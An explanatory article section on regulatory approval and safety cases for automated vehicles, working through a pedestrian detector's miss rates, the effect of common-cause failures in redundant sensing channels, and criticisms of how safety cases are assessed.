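In December 2021, Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot under UN Regulation No 157, an earlier set of rules for automated lane keeping. The first version drove in slow motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h and handed control back to the driver when necessary. The authority approved this whole function and did not issue a general certificate for the networks that interpret the camera images.

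The form for an EU certificate has entries where the authority records the operational design domain, the sensors and how the maker installs them, the software identification, the test report and the maker's safety documents. The authority also attaches its assessment report. The form has no entry for the error rate of a single component, so another maker could not look up the detector's miss rate there and use it for a different car.

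More approvals are likely. In March 2026 the EU removed earlier limits on vehicle numbers and allowed large-scale production of cars that park themselves, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026). Officials were still drafting guidance on what evidence manufacturers should provide under the UN rules. A revised version was due to be submitted in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

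Mutual recognition makes this guidance more important, because one authority's judgement can open many markets. During the negotiations, Switzerland asked whether authorities that only accept another country's approval would also need the required competencies. The British delegate explained that only the authority granting the approval would need them, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

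### A combined case for the pedestrian detector

Suppose a manufacturer uses the detector in a robotaxi. Its engineers treat day, dry night and wet night as strata, and later compare the expected share of each with the share the fleet encounters.

| Class | Miss rate in tests | Expected share | Share in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.05% | 70% | 60% |
| Dry night | 0.10% | 20% | 20% |
| Wet night | 0.45% | 10% | 20% |
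| Overall miss rate | | 0.10% | 0.14% |

The field data raise the estimate from 1 in 1,000 to 1.4 in 1,000, although the detector is unchanged. The engineers can correct the estimate at once, or stop the taxis from operating on wet nights until they have a better detector.

Fleet data can also show that the classes are too coarse. Based on the test results, engineers would expect nine misses in 2,000 labelled encounters on wet nights. If they find 18, chance is an unlikely explanation, because a true average of nine would produce 18 or more only about once in 190 such samples. The wet nights in service probably differ from those in the tests in some way that affects the network, perhaps because more people carry umbrellas. The record doesn't identify the cause, but it narrows the search to wet nights.

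The maker still has to limit the harm from the remaining misses. Salako and Muhammad describe a Doer/Checker/Fallback design, in which a learned channel proposes how the car should move and a separate checker accepts or rejects each proposal. After a rejection, the car can switch to a fallback that brings it to a state of minimal risk. The checker could be a conventional program that uses radar to detect anything in the car's path, whether or not it resembles a person. The maker can then specify and test the checker like ordinary software, but also has to know how often radar fails to detect a pedestrian.

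The EU regulation lists redundant and diverse systems as possible designs but doesn't require them. A manufacturer that uses a backup must explain how the system switches to it and the limits of its effectiveness. The approval authority also simulates faults in individual units to see how the vehicle reacts. This shows what happens when one channel fails, but two working channels can still miss the same person. The authority's checks with hard-to-detect objects are more relevant to that risk.

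### How much protection do two dependent channels give?

Assume that each channel misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, and the car fails to brake only if both miss. If the misses are independent, this happens once in a million encounters. Now suppose that a share s of each channel's misses comes from causes that defeat both, and the rest are independent. With p for the miss rate of one channel, the probability that both miss is

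s × p + ((1 − s) × p)²

If 5 per cent of each channel's misses have shared causes, those causes contribute 0.00005 to the probability that both channels miss the same person, and independent causes contribute less than 0.000001. Both channels therefore miss about 1 person in 20,000, which is 50 times as many as if all their misses were independent.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Both channels miss |
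|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 20% | 1 in 5,000 |

Adding a third channel barely helps if the same causes defeat it too, because the failure rate can't fall below 1 in 20,000. Making both channels ten times more reliable cuts the rate only tenfold, to about 1 in 200,000, whereas it would cut the rate a hundredfold if the channels were independent. Removing the shared causes usually helps more than improving each channel separately.

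The difference could decide whether the robotaxi is acceptable. Suppose it has to brake for a pedestrian once every 40 hours, and one collision in ten is fatal. Missed pedestrians would cause 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour if the channels were independent, but about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ if they shared 5 per cent of their misses. The second rate is above the EU's indicative figure for deaths of every kind.

Channels can be dependent without any single cause that defeats both. Imagine that 1 per cent of encounters happen in low sun, where each channel misses 7 per cent of people, and that each misses only 0.03 per cent elsewhere. The average is still 1 in 1,000. Even if the two channels fail independently in low sun and independently everywhere else, they both miss 0.07 × 0.07 of the people in low sun, or about 1 in 200. Low sun accounts for one encounter in 100, so the overall rate is again about 1 in 20,000.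 In general, for two channels that find the same conditions equally difficult, the probability that both miss is

p² + the variance of the miss rate between conditions

The variance is zero only if all conditions are equally difficult. A test that randomly mixes sunny and cloudy pictures gives the right average for each channel, but squaring that average gives the wrong answer for the pair.

Different sensors can remove much of this dependence. If the second channel is a radar that misses 1 in 1,000 people whatever the light, both channels again miss the same person only one time in a million. But some situations may be difficult for both the radar and the camera. For example, a parked van can hide most of a child from the camera while the van's strong radar echo masks the child's weaker one.

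Proving independence by testing would take a lot of data. To show directly, at 95 per cent confidence, that both channels miss the person in at most 1 in a million encounters, engineers need three million encounters in which at least one channel finds the person. Checking whether the second channel also missed the people the first one missed doesn't reduce that number. If the second channel missed none of 300 such people, the proportion missed by both is probably below 1 per cent, but this supports a joint miss rate of only 1 in 91,000 and takes about 300,000 encounters. Getting the proportion below 0.1 per cent takes 3,000 of the first channel's misses, and therefore three million encounters. To use a smaller test, engineers have to rely on knowledge of how the sensors work and of the conditions in which each has trouble.

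### Criticisms of combined safety cases

Engineers may write a safety case to support a conclusion they have already reached. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. In his official review in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found that people had treated the Nimrod's safety case as paperwork because they assumed an aircraft that had flown for 30 years was safe anyway. The long service had made them less inclined to look for dangers, even though nobody had used it to make a statistical proven-in-use argument.

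One response is to make the search for weaknesses part of the case. Salako and Muhammad cite an approach called Assurance 2.0, in which engineers explicitly address "defeaters", or reasons a claim might be false, and treat the evidence probabilistically. For the pedestrian detector, one defeater would be that the network labelling the field recordings misses the same people as the detector. Another would be that both channels have trouble beside parked vans. Listing defeaters helps an assessor challenge the argument, although nobody can prove that the list is complete either.

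Critics can also object that the assessor sees too little. Under the EU regulation, the authority spot-checks whether the safety argument is understandable, logical and reflected in the vehicle. The manufacturer can keep the most detailed analyses and only has to make them available for inspection. In session reports published by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative explained that the new UN rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* but called them a beginning and not definitive validation of the technology.

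Richard Damm, who chairs the UN working party behind the proposal, told AFP that the regulation was "not a compromise on safety". A good argument against relying on fixed tests alone is that a maker could train a network to recognise the standard test dummies without making it much better at recognising people. EU authorities can check any performance requirement with tests of their own choice and ask for the data behind the maker's reports. How well this works will depend on their expertise and how many surprise tests they carry out.

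A harder problem is that the three kinds of evidence can share a mistake. The same engineers may choose the test classes, decide which conditions to record in the field and set the limits at which the monitor intervenes. If they overlook an important condition, it can be missing from all three. The National Academies warn that a learned monitor which checks whether the car is still within its operational design domain will also make mistakes. Detectors of unfamiliar objects can also make mistakes, because a network learns only the features it needs for its training task. If a new object differs from the known ones in some other feature, the network may treat it as familiar.

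The National Academies conclude that learned perception will never be perfect and that engineers have to design the rest of the system accordingly. For example, if a car can't identify something 100 metres ahead, it can slow down and get a better view as it approaches. This reduces the danger even if nobody knows why the network was uncertain. It doesn't help when the network confidently but wrongly reports an empty road. The safety of anyone in the car's path then depends on a second sensor that doesn't share the error.
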